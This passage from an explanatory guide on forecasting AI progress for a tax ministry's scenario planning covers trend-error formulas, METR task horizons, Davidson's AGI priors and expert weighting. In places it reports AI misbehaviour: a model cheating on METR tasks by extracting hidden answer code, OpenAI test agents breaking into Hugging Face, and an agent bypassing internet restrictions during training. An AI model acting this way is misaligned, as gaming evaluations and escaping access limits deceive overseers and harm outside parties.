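Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this error and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They assume that the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and that later shocks do not cancel earlier ones. The typical error is then about

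K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate of the trend, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term, τ, covers the shocks still to come. The second, τ²/m, covers the chance that the planner has misjudged the trend itself, a mistake that grows with every year of projection.

| Past yearly changes (m) | Error 2 years ahead, in multiples of K | Error 10 years ahead |
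|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 33 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Projecting ten years ahead instead of two makes the error about three times as large. A longer record of past data reduces the ten-year error by a third but hardly improves a two-year projection.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by picking a past year, using only the six years of data up to then, and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another. Planners who use the simple formula should therefore widen their ranges by about 40%.

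For solar panels, the trend was a fall of about 10% a year, K was 0.15 and the record had 33 yearly changes. With the correction for runs of good and bad years, the forecast price after two years is 82% of today's, with a one-standard-error range (about two thirds of outcomes) of 63% to 107%. After ten years the forecast is 37%, with a range of 18% to 76%. A planner can therefore be more confident that the price will have fallen after ten years than after two, but less confident about how far.

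The test probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to overestimate progress slightly, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

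Some forecasters use Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units produced instead of to time, but this does not improve forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two kinds of forecast mostly missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The formula also accounts only for the kinds of shock that occurred during the years the trend is based on. Extending the ministry's ten-year staffing decline of 1% a year gives about 17,400 staff in 2040. If the yearly shocks are typically 1%, the formula gives a 95% range of about 15,300 to 19,800. One of the ministry's first scenarios has staff falling to 8,000, which is far outside that range even with the 40% widening.

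### From 12 hours to a work-month

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a task horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings. The table shows when the task horizon would reach a month at four different doubling times, and how long it would be by 2030 at each. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, and the others come from METR.

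| Doubling time | Period it describes | Task horizon reaches a work-month | Task horizon at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | Early January 2027 | About 400 work-years |
| 3.5 months | Since 2024 | Mid-March 2027 | About 60 work-years |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | Mid-June 2027 | About 11 work-years |
| 196.5 days | Since 2019 | Late February 2028 | About 11 work-months |

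The four rates, all for the same technology, give dates for a work-month that fall within 14 months of each other. Less than two years after the last of those dates, the projections range from eleven months of work to four centuries. By mid-2040 the fastest and slowest projections differ by about 32 doublings, a factor of more than four billion, and even the slowest gives tasks that would take one person almost 700,000 years. The ministry could reasonably use the line to compare dates in 2027 and 2028, but the line's figure for 2040 is of no use to it.

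The measured rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228. With the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89 days, although none of the models had changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

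The starting point is uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a statistical mistake had made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the task horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The 12-hour figure includes the correction, but the doubling times of 89, 131 and 196.5 days predate it, so the starting point and the rates are not strictly comparable. The effect on the rate is probably small, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which over two years would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days.

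Other choices change the estimate more. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's task horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Also adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR also tried counting all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Although this improved the model's record, it lowered the task horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to fit failures on very easy tasks.

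Starting from a task horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours delays the projected date of a work-month horizon by three and a half months at the fast rate and seven and a half at the slow one. The choice of rate changes that date by more than a year. foxphilip therefore advises policymakers to pay more attention to the slope of the line than to the latest point on it. This is sound advice if they also remember how little data the slope is based on. During 2025 the leading models had task horizons of between one and four hours, and according to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Since the topics were public, a company could have raised its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

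Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. If that relationship held for task horizons, which improve faster than anything in their sample, K would be about 1. A projection two years ahead from six years of data would then have a standard error of about a factor of five either way. Starting from 12 hours, the slow rate gives 158 hours in February 2028, with a one-standard-error range of about 30 to 800. The fast rate gives about 3,500 hours, a little less than two standard errors above the slow projection. Six years of such noisy data would hardly be enough to tell the two rates apart. However, METR described its original trend as smooth, so the true shocks may be smaller.

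### When the measure reaches its ceiling

A test can no longer measure progress once a model passes nearly all of it. None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. At the fast rate, the trend line passes 16 hours in mid-March 2026, about five weeks after the 12-hour starting point.

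METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a task horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. By late June the slow line had reached about 20 hours and the fast line about 36. Both values fall within the ranges of the first two estimates, so those estimates fit either line.

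A ceiling in the technology itself would be harder to see. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's original data and finds a plateau plausible. METR replies that the data show no sign of slowing, and that fitting an S-curve to only its early part gives wildly different ceilings depending on small differences in the data. Both points can be true. If task horizons were following a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, towards a ceiling of 1,000 hours, then at 12 hours they would still be growing at about 99% of their initial rate, and no one could distinguish that from endless growth. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore good evidence that progress will continue next year, but weak evidence that it will still be continuing in 2035.

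### Shortages, feedback and pauses

Progress can also slow because an input runs short. Forecasters can easily check for this by extending the inputs along with the result. If the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2026 and its cost tripled every year, it would cost $243 billion in 2031 and $59 trillion in 2036, about half of what the world now produces in a year. Long before then, spending would have to grow more slowly or each dollar would have to buy more. Electricity, chips or suitable training data could run short even sooner. The Government Office for Science lists capability as an uncertainty and treats limits on computing power, data and algorithms as an open question within it.

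*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that one such limit will slow the recent trend in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been spending more of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. An input that rises from 1% to 50% of a budget has grown fiftyfold, but it can then double only once more unless the whole budget grows. If the rapid progress since 2024 came from this shift, the 196.5-day rate may be a better guide to 2030 than the 89-day one.

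Feedback would have the opposite effect, because if AI speeds up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less. The trend then reaches a work-month after about 293 days instead of 338. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 890 days, so the line would reach infinity in July 2028. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes this kind of growth from growth that is merely faster than exponential, and considers the latter much more likely in a realistic model. Which kind occurs depends largely on how long each new generation of AI takes to produce. If no doubling in the example could take less than 30 days, progress would speed up for about ten doublings and then continue at a steady 30 days per doubling.

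The same paper warns that task horizons are probably the wrong measure for detecting such an explosion, because they could become infinite without a comparable jump in other measures of intelligence. A system that could complete every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite task horizon but might be only a little more capable than its predecessor. Sarma and colleagues regard the proportion of AI research done by AI as the most relevant early indicator of a sudden jump. Only the AI companies can track it properly, and competition gives them reasons not to disclose it.

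*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) shows that planners cannot count on the date of the explosion becoming clearer as it approaches. In its model, research ideas arrive at random and each one speeds up the next. The uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks in days but not as a proportion of that time. Someone who expects the explosion in 20 months, give or take 10, will later expect it in 2 months, give or take 1. The forecast date also jumps earlier with each new idea and gradually moves later between ideas. So a response that takes a year to prepare has to start while the expected wait is still comfortably longer than a year. The result applies only to this class of models and assumes that forecasters already know how fast ideas arrive on average.

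Forecasts from early 2026 show how quickly the starting point of an extrapolation can change. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* extrapolated METR's time-horizon trend to a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and from there even the slow rate leads to 38 hours by the end of the year. A related measure covers problems that a model has to solve without writing out its reasoning. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's model at roughly 15 to 40 minutes on this measure. The same team had earlier used data up to April 2026 to project 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

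People can also decide to stop. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

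A two-week pause would be too short to show up on METR's chart. At 89 days per doubling, it would leave a company about 10% below the line, which is far less than the error on any single estimate. A one-year pause by every leading company would leave task horizons 17 times lower than the fast line predicts, or 3.6 times lower than the slow one. If only one company paused, the line might not change at all, since it follows the best model from any company. Shelving a release could flatten the line even while the unreleased model was already working inside the company, because METR reports task horizons only for public models. A plateau of that kind should not reassure planners who are concerned about cyberattacks.

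### How often trends jump

Farmer and Lafond's data included some abrupt changes of trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The research group AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps, and Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). For each technology, the group extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new invention had delivered at once. Across 37 trends, it found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress. The first atomic bombs did so for the power of explosives by weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable did so for the speed of messages across the ocean. The group also found 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

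About a third of the trends contained at least one of the very large jumps. Grace treats that share as an upper limit at best for all technologies, because AI Impacts chose many of its trends after someone suggested that they contained a jump. The share also depends on what is measured. A telegraph cable greatly increased the speed of messages across the Atlantic but not of parcels, and anyone looking for jumps will tend to measure message speed.

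The average trend had about one very large jump per thousand years. At that rate, a particular trend would have about a 1.4% chance of one between 2026 and 2040, and ten independent trends would have about a 13% chance of at least one. But some of the records go back to antiquity, when inventions were rarer, so the modern rate could be higher despite the biased selection.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress can miss large, sudden gains in AI because the trend is already so fast. Suppose a new model raised the task horizon from 12 hours to 96 overnight. That is three doublings, or less than nine months of progress at the fast rate. AI Impacts would not count it even among the smaller jumps, which start at ten years of progress, or 41 doublings at that rate. The ministry could therefore accept that very large jumps are rare and still be unprepared for a month in which AI went from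 doing a day's work to doing two weeks' work.

### From task horizons to tax audits

A long task horizon can easily mislead people about what AI can do at work. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the measure wrote that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. A task horizon does not measure how long an AI can work unsupervised, and a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a task horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

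METR gives three reasons why AI with a task horizon of eight hours would not automate every job. The task times come from people new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, while an experienced employee who knows the files would be much faster. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also tidy, with success criteria that a computer can check, and AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons. It expects task horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

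The ministry's planners can now return to 2033. Suppose an audit of an ordinary company takes an inspector a work-month, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. The ministry needs the software to succeed 80% of the time rather than half. At that standard, Opus 4.6 can do tasks of only about 70 minutes, which adds 3.4 doublings. If task horizons are also 100 times shorter for audits than for software tasks, that adds another 6.6, for a total of 13.8. The fast rate then gives mid-2029 and the slow rate mid-2033. If the gap between audits and software tasks is 1,000-fold, the dates become April 2030 and April 2035.

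On these assumptions, 2033 is a reasonable date for slower progress, but the ministry should also test its plan against a version of "Second signature" in which the software is ready in 2029. The gap between audits and software is the least certain of the three numbers. The ministry can reduce that uncertainty more easily than it can resolve the disagreement about doubling times, by giving current AI systems a few hundred closed cases and comparing their results with what its inspectors found.

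The ministry can't work out from these dates how many inspectors it will need. In both "Second signature" and "Empty desks", software can audit an ordinary company by 2033. The ministry needs different numbers of inspectors in the two scenarios because officials really examine each penalty in only one of them, and METR's data contain no information about whether officials will do so.

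## Calibrating scenarios when there is little history

The tax ministry now has a date for capable audit software, 2033, and plausible earlier and later dates. It does not know how much weight to give each one, and no forecaster has a track record on AGI that it could use to decide. Sarma and colleagues call this the calibration problem.

Some forecasts of AGI have already failed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But until AGI arrives, we can only show that a forecast was wrong if it was too early. A 1965 forecast of 2050 can't be judged yet, so the record so far would look poor even if many of the remaining forecasts were excellent.

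Sarma and colleagues rely on a well-known analysis of past AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. It examined 95 predictions and reported that those of experts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". The comparison of experts with non-experts is unreliable because it rested on a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed this out in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The paper also found that more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the date they were made, and this finding does not depend on the misread column. Planners who hear a forecast of "about twenty years" should remember that people have been making that forecast for a long time.

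### What a planner can still check

The lack of a record for AGI itself leaves several parts of a scenario open to testing.

| Part of the scenario | What to check it against | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as computing power and investment | Years of measurements | How much capability they will buy |
| The experts consulted | Questions with known answers | Whether their skill carries over to AGI |
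| Intermediate steps, such as buying software | Past projects of the same kind | Steps that have no precedent |
| The width of the range | How often earlier ranges contained the outcome | Futures that nobody has described |

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, as highly robust signals. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. They rate forecasts of particular years and of economic effects low. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, so a high rating doesn't mean that a signal predicts the date of AGI well.

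Intermediate steps are often the easiest to calibrate. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one in six projects had overruns averaging 200% in cost and almost 70% in schedule. The ministry expects its new payment system to take four years. On this evidence, whatever its view of AGI, it should allow for roughly a one-in-six chance that the system will take about seven years.

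### A starting probability for AGI

Flyvbjerg and Budzier's projects form a reference class, a group of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. AGI has no obvious reference class. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) looked for several imperfect ones instead, and asked what someone should believe if they knew only that people had been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

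Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that might have produced AGI. Let f be the chance that the very first trial would succeed. After n failures, the chance in the next trial is

1 / (n + 1/f)

Setting f = 1/300 is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success in 300 trials. Adding 70 real failures lowers the estimate to 1 in 370. The chance of no AGI in the next 14 years is the product of each year's chance of failure, 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 382/383, which simplifies to 369/383. The chance of AGI by 2040 is therefore 14/383, or 3.7%. With f = 1/100, it is 14/183, or 7.7%.

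Choosing f is harder than doing the calculation. Laplace's rule of succession amounts to setting f at 1/2, which would give a 16% chance of AGI by 2040. But it would also have implied a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research, which is implausibly high for such an ambitious project. Davidson used four reference classes to find a better value.

| Reference class | What it suggests for f | How informative Davidson finds it |
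|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

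The best data are on mathematical conjectures, the class that least resembles AGI. For the most relevant class, Davidson listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, then had to correct for the bias of including only successes. He chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and considers all four arguments fairly weak.

Even so, the formula corrects the common mistake of treating seventy years without AGI as strong evidence that it is far off. If f is 1/300, those years lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. To get below 1% by 2040, a forecaster needs an f of less than about 1/1300, which implies even odds in 1956 that AGI would take more than 1,300 years. Sceptics may have good reasons for so low a figure, but they cannot justify it by the failures since 1956.

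A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a 2022 guide to the framework, called it useless because AGI has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson's reply, in effect, is that the framework can do without trials. When f, the first-trial probability, is 1/300, the formula gives an even chance of success within the first 299 years, and someone can hold that view without believing that research consists of separate attempts. This seems right, but it doesn't make f any easier to choose.

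A more serious limitation is that the framework leaves out any evidence about how close AGI is. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the framework's near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems were so far from AGI. Now that systems complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working day, it probably makes them too low.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which ten thousand people work on AI should arguably count for more than one in which a hundred do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far. He sets each trial's probability of success so that this version would give the same answers as the calendar version if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930.

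His central estimate is that AI research has grown by 11% a year. That amounts to about 10.5 successive 1% increases each year instead of 4.2, so each calendar year counts as two and a half ordinary ones. The past 70 years then count as 174, and the 14 years to 2040 count as 35. With f = 1/300, the chance by 2040 rises from 3.7% to about 6.8%. There are also more past failures to account for, but when f is this small they matter much less than the extra future attempts.

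Davidson's other version counts 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest training run. He assumes that five doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research. His own figures are for AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
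| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson weighed all of these, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

The last row depends on how much companies spend. Davidson assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in his cautious case and $100 billion in his aggressive one. The Government Office for Science expects the largest runs to cost over a billion dollars by 2027, more than ten times his cautious figure and nine years earlier. Anyone who accepts this way of counting should therefore now start from the upper part of his range, but also expect the trials to slow down once spending can no longer grow so quickly.

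For the ministry, a reasonable starting probability for AGI by 2040 is between 1% and 20%. This is not yet a forecast, because it takes into account only that nobody has built AGI since 1956 and ignores everything else people have learned about AI in that time.

### Borrowing the pace of older technologies

There is much more historical evidence about how technologies are adopted than about how they are invented. The Government Office for Science uses this evidence to set the pace of adoption in its scenarios for 2030, but has to depart from it in the two scenarios with the fastest adoption.

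| Scenario | Pace of adoption | Firms using AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Electrification in the early 20th century | A small proportion have integrated it successfully |
| Open Frontier | The internet in the early 21st century | A sizeable minority |
| Augmented Growth | Smartphones in the 2010s | Around half |
| Transformation Economy | Unprecedented | The majority |
| Take-Off | Unprecedented | Most |

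A planner can check an analogy to an earlier technology by turning it into a growth rate. On a standard S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year. Electric motors' share of the power in American factories rose from about 5% to half in two decades, so the ratio of electric to other power rose from 1:19 to 1:1, or about 16% a year. Smartphone ownership among American adults rose from 35% in 2011 to 77% in late 2016, according to the Pew Research Center, so the ratio of owners to non-owners grew by about 39% a year.

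About one in four British firms uses AI in 2026. If adoption grows at the pace smartphones did, the share would reach half in 2029 and 56% in 2030, which fits Augmented Growth well. At the pace of electrification, it would reach about 37% in 2030 and half around 2033. Slow Burn counts only firms that have successfully integrated AI, so its share for 2030 can be lower than 37% and still fit the electrification pace. Even in firms that use AI today, fewer than a third of employees use it, according to the Government Office for Science.

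By 2040 the same two rates give 72% and 97%, so for a ministry predicting whether the companies it audits will use AI, the choice of analogy matters less than for 2030. Neither rate helps much in predicting how deeply those companies will use it. People could buy smartphones without rebuilding anything, while factory owners had to change their buildings. The analogies are most useful when planners can tell which kind of change they face.

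"Unprecedented" is a weaker entry than the others because it has no number. Extending the range beyond history is sensible when the technology may be able to install itself, but the two fastest scenarios would be easier to judge if they gave a rate. For example, the ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it could double every year. Starting from 1:3, 84% of firms would use AI by 2030.

### Weighting experts by what they get right

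When there is little history to draw on, planners ask experts, who disagree. Convergence Analysis, a research group that set out a programme of AI scenario planning in 2024, cites a forecasting tournament whose results appeared in July 2023. The tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Months of debate hardly changed either group's estimates. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting should count for more.

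Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed a way to create such a basis. In his classical model, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts first answer test questions from their own field whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. The ministry might ask what share of the restaurants it audited last year owed more tax. For each question, the experts give three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They then answer the questions that matter in the same way, and the organiser weights their answers by how well they did on the test questions.

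On 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true answer fall below their lowest number, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above their highest.

| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | Accuracy score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | | |
| Anna | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 94% |
| Boris | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0.026 | 2.0 | 6% |

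The accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score, whose values are invented for this example, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, scaled so that all the weights add up to 100%. Boris's information score is twice Anna's, but seven of the 20 answers fell outside his ranges when only two should have, so he has almost no influence. The full method also gives zero weight to any expert whose accuracy score is below a set minimum.

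Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). The true answers to the questions that matter are seldom known, so they set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and information. If the two were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand trials.

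However, the win came from narrower ranges. On accuracy alone, equal weights did better on the held-out questions. A company that has to choose one estimate may gladly accept this trade-off, but a scenario planner has less reason to, because their main worry is that the real future will fall outside the range.

Robert Clemen had been more sceptical in a 2008 comment on the method. He retested 14 earlier studies by holding back one question at a time, and performance weights beat equal weights in only nine, which could easily be luck. He also argued that the scoring could encourage experts to report something other than what they believe. Defenders of Cooke's method replied that holding back single questions puts performance weights at a disadvantage. In 2015 the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe questioned whether the gains were large and reliable enough to justify unequal weights.

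For advanced AI, the hardest question is whether the test resembles the task. The ministry can test experts on next year's benchmark scores, but not on 14-year forecasts of a technology that does not exist. Sarma and colleagues also note that forecasters share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If everyone on a panel has read the same three reports, weighting their forecasts, equally or unequally, will not remove a mistake they all share.

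The ministry can still use the test questions to estimate how much to widen a range. Boris's "90%" ranges contained the true answer for 13 of 20 questions, or 65%. If his errors follow the usual bell curve, a true 90% range would have to be about 1.8 times as wide. So if he says that audit software will be ready between 2030 and 2036, the ministry should read this as 2028 to 2038. A correction based on 20 questions is rough, but it is better than using his range unadjusted.

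### Questions whose answers would change the forecast

Two experts who disagree about 2100 may agree on what to expect by 2030 if one of them is right. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding questions about such early signs. A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome and works back through nearer events. At each branch, forecasters estimate the probability of the event, and the probability of the distant outcome if the event happens and if it does not.

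Between 2022 and 2023, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and obtained 75 questions whose answers might change their minds about the risk from AI. Eight superforecasters then forecast whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, conditional on the answers to such questions. On average, questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Forecasters can now also address the 2100 outcome on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

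A simplified example shows what "informative" means. Suppose the ministry gives a 40% chance that software will be able to audit an ordinary company by 2033. It considers two questions about 2027:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Forecast for 2033 if yes | Forecast for 2033 if no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI match inspectors' findings in 80% of 300 closed cases? | 30% | 75% | 25% | 21 points |
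| Does a leading company release a new flagship model by June? | 95% | 40.5% | 30.5% | 1 point |

The second question will get more press attention, but it is nearly worthless to the ministry because everyone already knows the answer. A question is useful only if its answer is uncertain and the scenarios that follow from each possible answer differ greatly.

The table also allows an immediate check. The forecasts on the two branches, weighted by each branch's probability, must average to the original 40%: 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40%. People who fill in the branches by intuition often fail this check. If the ministry's experts had said 75% and 35%, the average would have been 47%, and one of the four numbers would have to change.

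The nine-fold advantage deserves some caution because it comes from eight people saying how they would change their minds, which people can misjudge. The platforms' popular questions also weren't designed to shed light on human extinction. The ministry can still benefit from routinely asking what a question could change before paying someone to track it, even if the ratio doesn't hold.

### What the panel's percentages mean

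The obvious source for scenario weights is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Many of the panel's questions will resolve soon enough to give the experts a track record. For example, the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030.

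The panel also considered three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but not transformative. The moderate scenario lies between them. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for moderate progress.

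The question asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) states the result more accurately: the average expert thinks that 23% of the panel will say the world most closely resembles rapid progress.

The share of the panel expected to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the chance that a majority will choose it. An expert who is certain that the panel will split 23-49-28 gives the same answers as one who expects a unanimous panel and sees a 23% chance that it will choose "rapid". The first sees no chance of a majority for rapid progress, while the second sees a 23% chance. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance of a majority from zero to just under 46%, since a bare majority in almost 46% of futures and no votes in the rest would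 average 23%. A planner who uses 0.28, 0.49 and 0.23 as scenario weights assumes that expected vote shares equal scenario probabilities, which the survey did not test.

The figures show that the panel expects its members to disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Planners should therefore define scenarios by things people can count, such as how many closed cases the software gets right, rather than by a word like "rapid", which informed people could still argue about afterwards.

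The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses the three scenarios in a more promising way, by asking how likely certain harms are under each one. These forecasts remain useful to people who disagree about how likely each scenario is. If the ministry's experts estimate the chance of a serious tax fraud using AI at 10% under slow progress, 20% under moderate progress and 50% under rapid progress, a sceptic and an enthusiast can each weight those estimates by their own probabilities for the scenarios.

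### Changing the weights as evidence arrives

Suppose the ministry gives slow progress a weight of 0.3, moderate progress 0.5 and rapid progress 0.2. Under slow progress, software still cannot audit an ordinary company in 2040. Under moderate progress, it can do so in the early or mid-2030s, and under rapid progress, before 2030. The ministry plans a trial on 300 closed cases for 2027 and writes down in advance how likely the software would be, under each scenario, to match the inspectors in 80% of them.

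The software passes. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the likelihood of what happened, then divides by the total so that the new weights add up to 1.

| Scenario | Weight before | Likelihood of passing | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Rapid | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.39 | 1.00 |

The moderate scenario's weight hardly changes, because its likelihood of 0.4 is close to the overall probability of 0.39. Nearly all the weight that shifts moves from the slow scenario to the rapid one. Had the software failed, the likelihoods for slow, moderate and rapid would have been 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the weights would have become 0.44, 0.49 and 0.07.

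The rule can also update Davidson's starting point with present evidence. His research-based version gives a 6.8% chance of AGI by 2040. If someone thinks that today's AI systems are five times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't, the odds rise from about 0.073 to 0.365, which is a 27% chance. That is within the 20% to 50% that AI researchers gave for 2040 when asked about machines doing every task. The factor of five is a judgement, but stating it explicitly lets a colleague who prefers a factor of two redo the calculation and get 13%.

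Two mistakes can distort the calculation. One is counting the same evidence twice. If a second AI model passes the trial a month later and the ministry applies the same likelihoods again, the weight on rapid progress rises from 0.41 to 0.61. But if the two companies used similar training methods, the second pass was nearly certain once the first had happened, and the weights should barely move. Before each update, the ministry should ask how likely the new observation was given everything it had already seen.

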